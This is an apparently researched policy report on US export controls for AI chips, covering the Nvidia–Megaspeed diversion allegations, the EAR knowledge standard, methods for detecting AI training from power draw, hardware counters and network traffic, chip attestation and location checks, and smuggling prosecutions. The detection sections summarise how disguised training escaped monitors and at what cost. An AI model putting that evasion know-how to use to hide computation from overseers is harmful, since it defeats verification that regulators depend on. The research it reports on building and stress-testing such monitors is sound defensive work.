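Bloomberg later found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia also told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia declined to comment on those two. In November 2025 Nvidia had told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there.

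In November 2025, five months after the date Nvidia gives for its ban on sales and shipments, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records that Stanciuc (2026) cites from Bloomberg in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements, but the November shipment seems too large to consist only of those. Another supplier may have delivered the chips. The Reuters records include purchases from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Stanciuc also mentions an $804 million order for GB300s from an Inspur-linked supplier.

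If those were the same chips, Nvidia's no-sell list did not stop a company that already had Nvidia's products from selling them to Megaspeed. Aivres did not answer Reuters' questions. Nvidia said it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to Aivres. Nvidia also says it asked the US government whether it had to cut off Megaspeed and was told no.

### The Chinese customers and the investigations

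In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had sent Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Senator Tom Cotton then asked the Commerce Department to investigate, according to a Reuters article by Cherney. His letter (Cotton, 2025) called the matter "yet another case of diversion" through shell companies and subsidiaries. The remote service that the Times reported does not by itself support that charge, because chips that serve Chinese users from Malaysia have not gone to China.

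Journalists have since used company filings to trace a financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). They also found that Megaspeed owned seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, so checking its ownership could involve a lot of work. According to *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), the New York Times reported that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba and that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called the allegations "groundless". Even if they are true, a supplier would have needed a licence under the military-intelligence rules only if it knew of a use those rules cover, and a tie to a laboratory doesn't establish that.

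A more serious allegation is that chips went to China itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai. Huang replied in written testimony that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". When asked whether he knew of any diversion, Teter said, "I don't think I know that even today". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

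On 23 November 2026 BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed, Apex and five related or associated companies to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

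Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether Megaspeed's listing could block AI chips, because it lacked the usual footnote on foreign-made goods. BIS rejected this, and one official said existing rules already cover advanced chips made abroad, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading the criminal investigation into Megaspeed and that the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at Justice's request. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed as of 24 November. Singapore is investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports the prime minister as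 saying that police had earlier questioned the former chief executive and released her because they found no basis for prosecution.

### Does the knowledge test reward ignorance?

A seller can lose business by investigating its buyers. Suppose five new cloud companies each order 1,024 chips, and one secretly plans to rent all of its chips to a customer in Beijing. A seller that investigates all five may discover the plan and lose a fifth of its sales, while one that asks nothing can supply all five. Even if the second seller realises that one buyer in five is likely to be a problem, a 20 percent chance is hardly the "high probability" that BIS requires for knowledge.

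Defenders of the test would object that the second seller is unlikely to be so lucky. All five buyers are new, and BIS treats a customer with no purchases before October 2022 as a red flag. A seller that sees a red flag and asks nothing risks an accusation of self-blinding, while one that asks and receives plausible lies has records to show it was deceived. The law firm Hughes Hubbard thinks BIS is preparing to bring more cases based on "high probability". If it does, careful sellers will have a bigger advantage.

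A buyer's recent founding is a weak warning sign because it also fits nearly every honest start-up. A prosecutor would have trouble proving from the buyer's age alone that the seller knew a violation was probable. Sellers may also respond by collecting signatures without checking them, which adds paperwork but teaches them very little about the buyer.

Teter defended Nvidia by comparing its chips to laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers also cannot say where all their products are. The comparison is fair for a single chip but weaker for an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars, because few customers can place such an order and an auditor's visit costs very little relative to its value.

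Nvidia lost a large customer because of its visits to Malaysia, but the visits also gave it a reason to stop selling, which it can now show to investigators. They did less to protect anyone else, because the 2025 guidance doesn't tell sellers to report a refused inspection to BIS. For the 17 months between Nvidia's decision to stop selling and the Entity List announcement, another supplier that searched the US lists for Megaspeed would have found nothing.

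BIS could instead require sellers to obtain certain facts before they ship, as it does for H200 sales to China. A seller missing any of those facts could not ship, regardless of what it knew or suspected. The requirement would mean more paperwork for honest buyers, and a buyer could still lie on the form.

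## Whether training can be detected from outside

Once the servers are running, the best evidence of their use is inside the data centre. Under the safeguards for exported Crays, security staff read users' logs and inspected their programs, but few commercial customers would let a cloud provider do that. Some signs of training are visible without reading anyone's code or data, such as how many chips work together and how much electricity they draw. In experiments published in 2026, researchers used such signs to distinguish training from other work, mostly with more than 95 percent accuracy when nobody was hiding anything. None of these experiments used a real cluster of thousands of chips.

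### The signals

The simplest signals are the number of chips a customer rents together and how long it keeps them. These put an upper limit on how much training took place, but they don't show whether any did. Suppose the provider in Osaka rents 64 H100s to a customer for a week. That comes to 10,752 chip-hours, about 0.4 percent of what DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, so the provider can rule out a training run on that scale, but not fine-tuning, which can take minutes. A customer that rents 2,000 chips for two months has enough for a model like V3, but running a popular chatbot could keep the same chips just as busy.

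Electricity use reveals more because training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips run data through the model, work backwards through it, then change the parameters (the optimiser update). Inference only runs data through the model, so training uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

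Chips that train a model together usually pause after each step to combine their results. In the published measurements used in Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), power draw falls by about 30 percent during the pause, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference draws power less regularly because users send questions at unpredictable times. A monthly electricity bill can't show this difference, but a fast enough meter on the cable into the building might detect it.

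The chips also exchange a lot of data during those pauses, while chips that run separate copies of a finished model exchange little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using this difference to prevent large training runs. Each chip would have fast connections only within a small group, for example 128 chips, and slow connections to the rest. A group of 128 H100s would take about two and a half years to supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, but it could easily run the finished model.

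Memory use is a weaker clue. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip stores pending changes and some history along with the parameter itself. Running the trained model at 16-bit precision takes 2 bytes per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters would therefore need about 112 gigabytes for training and 14 for inference. But inference servers often fill their spare memory with intermediate results from users' conversations, so full memory could indicate either training or inference.

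Nvidia's chips have hardware counters that record their activity, and software on the server can read them without slowing the customer's work. The counters measure how busy the chip and its memory are, the chip's temperature and clock speeds, and how much data goes in and out.

### Who can see them

The table shows what each party can typically see when the cloud provider rents space in somebody else's building. If one company owns both the building and the servers, it has the information in both columns.

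| Signal | Chip maker | Building operator | Cloud provider | Visiting inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented together | Knows only how many it sold | Sees how many racks the provider fills | Knows the number for each customer | Can count servers, but needs records to match them to customers |
| Duration | No | Sees how long the racks draw power | Knows it from its invoices | Needs the provider's records |
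| Power draw | No | Measures the building and often each rack | Can measure each server | Can take a reading that day or leave a meter behind |
| Traffic between chips | No | Usually not | Yes, if it runs the network | Needs the provider's network records |
| Memory use and counters | Only if the provider shares them | No | Yes, unless the customer controls the whole machine | Needs the provider's readings |

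The cloud provider is best placed to detect training, but it loses revenue if it reports a customer. An inspector could get continuous evidence by leaving a sealed meter in the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting electricity meters on the power supply to each server to count chip-hours, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect them.

### Experiments with hardware counters

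Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, inference for 352, and other work, such as scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, for 185. They recorded nine counters once a second and used labelled examples to fit a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of many decision trees. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, usually from 30 seconds of readings.

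The program mistook other work for training in about 3 percent of cases. At that rate, continuous monitoring would wrongly flag a chip that did only inference in about 88 half-minute intervals a day. A provider would therefore have to wait for repeated alarms, or for alarms on many chips at once, before confronting a customer.

The researchers also disguised 421 of the training runs, using 20 families of methods over five rounds, and improved the detector after each round. The detector caught most of the training disguised with a family of methods it had not seen before, except when the person hiding the training could study an earlier version of the detector. In that case, it caught between 43 and 87 percent. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread across several chips. That is encouraging because large models need many chips, but the biggest machines in the test had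 only eight chips.

Rahman and Tajdari considered both a cloud provider watching its customers and a regulator watching the provider. The provider can usually trust the counters because it controls the software that reads them, although some customers rent a whole machine and install their own software. The regulator can't trust them as easily, because a dishonest provider could send false readings or replay old ones. The accuracy figures assume that nobody falsifies or replays readings.

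### Experiments with outside sensors

An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring the electricity directly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The optimiser update was the easiest part of training to recognise.

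The researchers also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The improved detector recognised at least 99 percent of the training under three of the four disguises, even without examples of them. Under the fourth, it recognised 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule for that case. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a company that hides its work this way needs more chips or more time.

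In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a chip drew during permitted work (inference and idling) and had a program flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. The experiment used 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 running a small language model of 168 million parameters. The program caught all 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between training and permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

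This method suits a customer that has promised to run only finished models. The provider wouldn't need to anticipate every way of hiding training, but it would need an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. If the recording omits a kind of permitted work, the monitor gives constant false alarms. If the customer secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can later miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

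One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if each of 758 H100s, the most that stay under the November 2026 threshold, produced one every 8.8 hours, the provider would get about 2,000 false alarms a day. It could discard many of them by checking whether other chips rented by the same customer produced an alarm at the same moment.

A meter for a whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues tested building-level metering on simulated data, because companies treat measurements from large sites as trade secrets. Their program looks for the rhythm of synchronised training, even when it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with the false alarm rate set at 1 percent. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection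 fell to about a third, because a full cycle of training also lasts about a second and its highs and lows cancel out.

The most effective disguise in the simulation escaped detection in 13 percent of runs after a full day. In a separate small training test, this disguise required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. The simulation is weaker evidence about inference than about training, because the researchers had to invent their own model of how inference uses power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, found that a power trace alone puts only a weak limit on how much undeclared computing could have taken place.

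In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged many of these signals easy to fake, for instance by accepting slower training. The 2026 experiments suggest that hiding training is harder than that, at least when the developer hasn't studied the monitor. They don't rule out evasion by a developer willing to use more computing power. A start-up might not be able to afford twice as much, but a government that badly wanted a particular model probably could.

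### Reinforcement learning and large-scale inference

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference that all these detectors rely on, because the model's attempts at problems are inference. If the same chips also update the parameters, a detector may still detect the updates. But if the developer runs the attempts on separate servers, a sensor there would detect only inference, even though the work is part of a training run.

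The experiments offer little guidance here. The ordinary training runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection consisted of supervised training, training spread over several chips, and fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded full fine-tuning and two variations on it. The building-meter study covers only training in which the chips work in step, and servers working on separate attempts don't need to do that.

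Network traffic might help a provider detect reinforcement learning. The servers that generate attempts at tasks need updated parameters from time to time, and for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 each full copy is about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A provider that saw such a copy arrive every hour would have good reason to ask questions, but a copy every few weeks would look like an ordinary chatbot update. Limits on fast connections between groups of chips are less effective against this kind of training, because separate groups can generate attempts with little communication.

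Large-scale inference can look like training too. A company might process millions of documents overnight, and its chips would repeat the same operations at regular intervals. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such batch work, or a group of servers that only reads users' prompts, may set off their detector. Very large models also run across many chips that constantly exchange data, so heavy traffic is weaker evidence of training than it would be for a small model.

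The definition of training in the May 2025 policy statement also doesn't settle every mixed case. The provider and BIS might know exactly what each chip was doing and still disagree about whether to call it training.

### Chips that report on their own work

Before these experiments, most proposals relied on the chips to keep records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design in which software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters. The developer would keep enough information about its training run to prove to an inspector that the run had produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unmonitored supply.

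Later proposals build on attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key stored in its hardware to sign a statement about its work. An outsider can check that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes three levels of detail: a meter that counts how much the chip has computed, a label for the type of work, and proof of particular facts about the work. The customer's code and data would stay private at every level.

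*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the most detailed level could work. Each chip would issue receipts for small pieces of computation. A secure processor would combine them and release only a conclusion, such as that a customer's training run stayed below a certain size. The proposal does not settle how to stop a customer from hiding extra computation in its inputs. For example, the customer might have used a large amount of undeclared computing to produce what it presents as training data.

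An inspector could also ask the customer to declare its work, then repeat a small part of it on trusted computers and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes this method. The inspector would need some protected way to use the customer's program and data, so this barely counts as checking from outside.

None of this is ready to support an export licence. Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator could rely on their method only if it had tamper-proof counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software, and they treat that hardware as the next problem to solve. Replacing the chips already in use would also take years.

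### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a less technical solution, requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report some training runs. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said in its announcement that the aim was to stop foreign hackers and other malicious actors from using American cloud services against the United States.

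*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies, would have required cloud providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, contact information and the internet addresses from which it used the service. Providers would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. The rule would have required them to check the customer's identity before opening an account and keep the records for two years after the account closed. The same requirements would have applied to foreign companies that resold American cloud services.

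The proposal would also have required providers and their foreign resellers to report known cases of foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the National Law Review. It left the technical criteria for such models to later rules. It used the EAR's definition of knowledge and didn't require providers to install a workload detector.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope and that the proposal gave too little guidance on how to comply. The definition was certainly broad. It included free trials and any service that offered storage or networking on which a customer could run its own software, so it would have covered many companies with no AI chips at all.

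Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule, which AGORA lists as proposed but not enacted. The duty to report training came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, a 2026 executive order takes a lighter approach, focusing mainly on federal cybersecurity, a voluntary framework for access to advanced models, and action against AI-enabled crime.

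Even if Commerce had finished the rule, it would not have covered the best-known cases of Chinese companies renting chips abroad. The rule applied to cloud services that Americans owned or that operated in the United States, and to foreign resellers of those services. A Japanese company that rented out its own servers in Osaka fell into neither group, so it would not have had to identify Tencent or report what Tencent trained.

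### Checking where a chip is

Congress has concentrated on the simpler question of whether chips are still where the buyer said they would be. One way to check is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Osaka sends a signal and gets the chip's signed reply 5 milliseconds later, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. Radio is faster than fibre, but would raise that limit only to 750 kilometres. The chip therefore cannot be in Shanghai, which is more than 1,300 kilometres from Osaka.

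A slow reply proves much less, because internet congestion and indirect routes can make a chip look farther away than it is, though never closer. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly near the chips. It also needs the chips to be switched on and connected, so it would not have located the Megaspeed equipment that was still in boxes.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that could help. It lets data-centre operators monitor the condition of their chips and keep an inventory, and press reports said it could also estimate which country a chip was in. An honest operator could use it to reassure a supplier, but a smuggler would not install it.

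The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make some kind of check compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion of advanced chips sent abroad, as far as this is practicable. Commerce could choose signal checks or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the audits could be announced in advance, which would let a buyer prepare for them. The criticism is fair, because inspectors learned little from planned visits to supercomputers in the 1990s.

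The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine. In November Congress was considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

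If the bill passes, it will help BIS find chips smuggled into China, but it will do little to enforce the November 2026 rule, which concerns chips that stay where the buyer said they would be. Every chip that Tencent used in Osaka could have passed a location check. Rahman and Tajdari likewise argue that registers and location checks are not enough unless the regulator also knows what the chips are doing.

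### Privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring can reveal more than inspectors need to know. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals to recover the design and even the parameters of AI models. Other researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active. A Chinese company might therefore see an American probe in a data centre as a tool for stealing its model, as might a Korean company using servers in the same room.

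Slower and coarser measurements reduce this risk. The nine counters contain no code, data or parameters, and a meter for the whole building combines the power use of all its customers. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, but their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 of the samples, so an auditor could discard the rest. This may not remove every secret, since even a crude power reading can show a competitor when a company has started training its next model.

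It also matters who receives the results. A cloud provider already has power readings and rental records, and can use them to decide when to question a customer without sharing them. A foreign government has less claim to them. The 2024 proposal would have addressed part of this problem by requiring providers to protect customers' records from third parties, for example with encryption. Continuous monitoring seems hard to justify for companies whose rented chips are below the November 2026 threshold and whose suppliers have seen no sign of military work. It is easier to defend as a condition of a licence, because the customer can refuse it by giving up the chips.

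The provider's choice of threshold affects honest customers too. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real case, while a provider would want fewer, because each one means questioning a paying customer. Rahman and Tajdari's detector gives a probability, so either could choose its own threshold without rebuilding the detector.

### What today's tools could prove

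Size is the easiest fact to prove. An inspector can count the servers in Osaka, read the model numbers and calculate their TPP. For the supercomputer clause, the inspector would also measure the floor and trace the network cables. Under the November 2026 rule, the inspector must also find out how much of that computing power Chinese customers can use, because the threshold depends on it. Separating their computing power from everyone else's, which Morrison Foerster suggests considering, would make this easier to check. A provider's records can show how much these customers can use at its own sites, but not what they rent from competitors.

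A visit proves where the servers were on that day. Signal checks could show that working chips stayed in roughly the same place afterwards, if the chips can sign their replies and the operator cooperates. This location evidence would be good evidence for the supercomputer clause, because that clause applies only to certain countries. A chip near a border might need a more precise check.

No sensor can detect where a customer's parent company is headquartered, so a provider has to find out from company registers, contracts and payments, much as the 2024 proposal would have required. Internet addresses are a useful clue if a supposedly Malaysian customer always connects from Shenzhen, but the customer can route its connection through another country or rent through a broker.

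A cloud provider with trustworthy counters could probably recognise ordinary training on its own servers, and would have a good chance of noticing many attempts to disguise it. Such a detection could justify questioning the customer or inspecting more closely. It would be much weaker as proof in an enforcement case, because the experiments used single chips, small machines or simulations, and the detectors might entirely miss reinforcement learning spread over several groups of servers. The detectors also put all training in one category, so they could not show whether a customer's work qualified for the exemption for recommender systems.

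Signals detectable from outside do not show whether a model is being trained for military use. A model that sorts hospital reports can have the same design, size and training schedule as one that sorts intelligence reports, and the chips would draw almost the same current for both. An investigator would need the training data, a contract or someone willing to talk to tell them apart.

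## How the clauses have been enforced

A web search found no public case of a penalty under the supercomputer clause in the four years since BIS issued it. The search did not cover every BIS order and court docket, and it did not look separately for cases based on the May 2025 guidance, though none of the cases described below relies on that guidance. The government has instead punished companies for selling to buyers on the Entity List and prosecuted people for sending chips to China that need a licence regardless of their use, and it can win these cases without proving what the chips were used to compute.

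Four years without a case is weak evidence that nobody broke the clause. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty more than six years after its shipment to a Russian weapons laboratory, so a breach from 2023 could still become public.

### Penalties and burden of proof

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and can ban a company from exporting. Each criminal violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors often add charges of conspiring to smuggle goods or to defraud the United States, each with a maximum sentence of five years.

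The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with the chip-design company Cadence lists what the government must prove for a criminal violation of the EAR. It must show that the defendant exported, or helped to export, something subject to the EAR without the required licence, and did so "knowingly and willfully". Acting willfully generally means knowing that the conduct was illegal. At a trial, prosecutors must prove all of this beyond reasonable doubt.

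A civil case can be much easier to prove when the buyer is on the Entity List. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* describes selling to a listed party without a licence as a strict-liability offence, so BIS can penalise a seller that did not know the buyer was listed. End-use clauses differ because knowledge is part of the rule.

| Unlicensed shipment | What BIS must show for a civil penalty | What prosecutors must add |
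|---|---|---|
| H100s sent directly to China | The type of chip and the destination | The seller acted knowingly and willfully |
| Ordinary processors for a company on the Entity List | The buyer's identity | The seller acted knowingly and willfully |
| Ordinary processors for a supercomputer in Shenzhen | The planned machine met the definition, and the seller knew or was aware of a high probability that the processors were for it | The seller acted willfully |

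The end-use clause matters only for goods that a seller could otherwise ship without a license, as Nvidia could with the H20 until April 2025. BIS announced no penalty for those H20 shipments. H100s need a license for China whatever their use, so a prosecutor who can prove that a seller shipped them there without one has no reason to show that they were meant for a supercomputer.

### Cadence and the university in Changsha

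The enforcement case closest to the supercomputer clause involves exports to the National University of Defense Technology, the military university that built Tianhe-2. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. It admitted that it and its Chinese subsidiary made at least 56 illegal exports to the university between February 2015, when the university was listed, and September 2020. The exports included 34 sales of hardware, software and chip designs and 22 loans of hardware, worth about $45.3 million in total.

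The charge turned on the buyer. Some of the goods were EAR99, which a seller can usually send to China without a licence, and prosecutors did not have to show what the university designed with them. The supercomputer clause would not have helped even if it had existed then, because it covers chips and computers but not the tools for designing them. (Another part of section 744.23 covers some design software for advanced chips.)

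Cadence's database listed the customer as the Central South CAD Center (CSCC), at 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. The university's campus included 54 Deya Road. Cadence's staff installed hardware on the campus and emailed software keys to university addresses. In May 2015 its head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Later that year a sales executive emailed an invitation to a manager at the university and, when it bounced, complained that his "invitation to CSCC is rejected".

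The attempts to hide the customer's name are the strongest evidence that staff did not think the sales were legal, because they would otherwise have had little reason to disguise it. Some staff also hid the connection from Cadence's compliance team, which had only one export control officer until 2019. One salesperson had a strong motive because commissions that may have come from this customer made up almost half of that person's pay in 2020.

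Cadence's compliance staff discovered the connection in 2020, and the company stopped selling to CSCC that September. It then let CSCC hand its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that worked with the university, and transferred more software and chip designs until February 2021. Phytium had assured Cadence that its products were not for military use. But Cadence knew that the earlier exports were illegal, so these transfers were a violation too.

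According to Mondaq, neither CSCC's letter of assurance nor Phytium's end-use certificates were enough to protect Cadence. Such documents do little to protect a company whose own files contradict them. Hughes Hubbard treats the settlement as a case about "reason to know" and awareness of a high probability. The settlement concerned a named buyer, but it is a useful precedent for end-use clauses because BIS would rely on the same definition of knowledge to enforce them.

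Cadence's criminal penalties came to about $117.8 million, a $72.5 million fine and $45.3 million in forfeiture, and the company accepted three years' probation. The fine was set 20 percent below the maximum because Cadence had cooperated and improved its controls. BIS imposed a separate civil penalty of $95 million. DOJ and BIS counted some payments towards both penalties, and Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues, in *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, put the net total at $140.6 million, about three times the value of the goods.

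### AI chip smuggling cases

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts about $974 million in diverted chips and servers across four federal cases brought since November 2025. That total is rough because, for one case, it uses payments received instead of the value of the goods. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes an earlier case from Los Angeles and counts 14 defendants.

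| Case | Goods, according to prosecutors | Alleged method | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Paperwork naming buyers in Singapore and Malaysia | Two arrests, then apparently a guilty plea and a short prison sentence |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s intercepted | A fake property company as the buyer | Charges against four people |
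| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | False labels and export papers | Guilty pleas by the owner and the company |
| Super Micro servers, New York | At least $510 million of servers | A front company and dummy servers | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers | Shipment through Kuala Lumpur | Arrest of the owner |

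In all five cases, the charges depended on the product and its destination, because the chips needed a licence for China and nobody had one. Prosecutors did not have to prove whether the final customers trained models, ran chatbots or built a supercomputer. The same is true of a smaller case described in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, in which three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips and send them to China through Thailand.

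Reports of these cases also use "supercomputer" more loosely than the EAR does. 3DTested's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* mentions ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers in the Tampa case. Even if each had contained eight H100s, together they would have reached about 5 petaflops at 64-bit precision, a twentieth of the EAR's threshold.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the largest case. A company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the company had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went there in about three weeks in the spring of 2025.

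According to EconoTimes, Super Micro's compliance team inspected the buyer's warehouse in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real ones had already left for China. That December, the night before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded a broker named Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the inspectors were fooled.

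An inspector would almost certainly have exposed this kind of fraud by switching on ten servers chosen at random instead of just counting the servers. Even if half of them had been genuine, the chance that all ten worked would have been about one in a thousand.

Sun pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Steven Chang, who ran the company's Taiwan office, is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a board-led investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme.

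On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Super Micro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers, and texted him that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If authentic, the message is much stronger evidence of knowledge than any red flag.

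Prosecutors also say that one of the customers was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. To win a conviction, they must prove that the defendants conspired to send servers to China, but they don't need to prove the military ties, because the servers required a licence for any customer there. This charge would not apply if Megaspeed had kept the servers in Malaysia and rented them to the same customers.

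Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu and the company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, according to Dallas Express, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

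Arnold & Porter (2025) describes export paperwork that misstated what the chips were and where they were going. Prosecutors say workers at an American warehouse also replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The payments connected the chips to China, and the false labels suggest the people involved knew they were breaking the law. Two other men accused in the wider investigation, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty.

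Prosecutors announced the case on the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Wire China points out that many of the smuggled chips were H200s. Exporters still need a licence to sell that chip to China, so the new policy does not excuse Hsu. But it is awkward for the government to call the chip a grave danger in court while approving its sale to selected Chinese buyers.

**ALX Solutions.** Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with violating the Export Control Reform Act. Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports* cites court papers showing that their company, ALX Solutions, received payments from Hong Kong and mainland China but none from the Southeast Asian buyers named in its paperwork. A $28.4 million invoice named a customer in Singapore, but a US official found no such company at the address.

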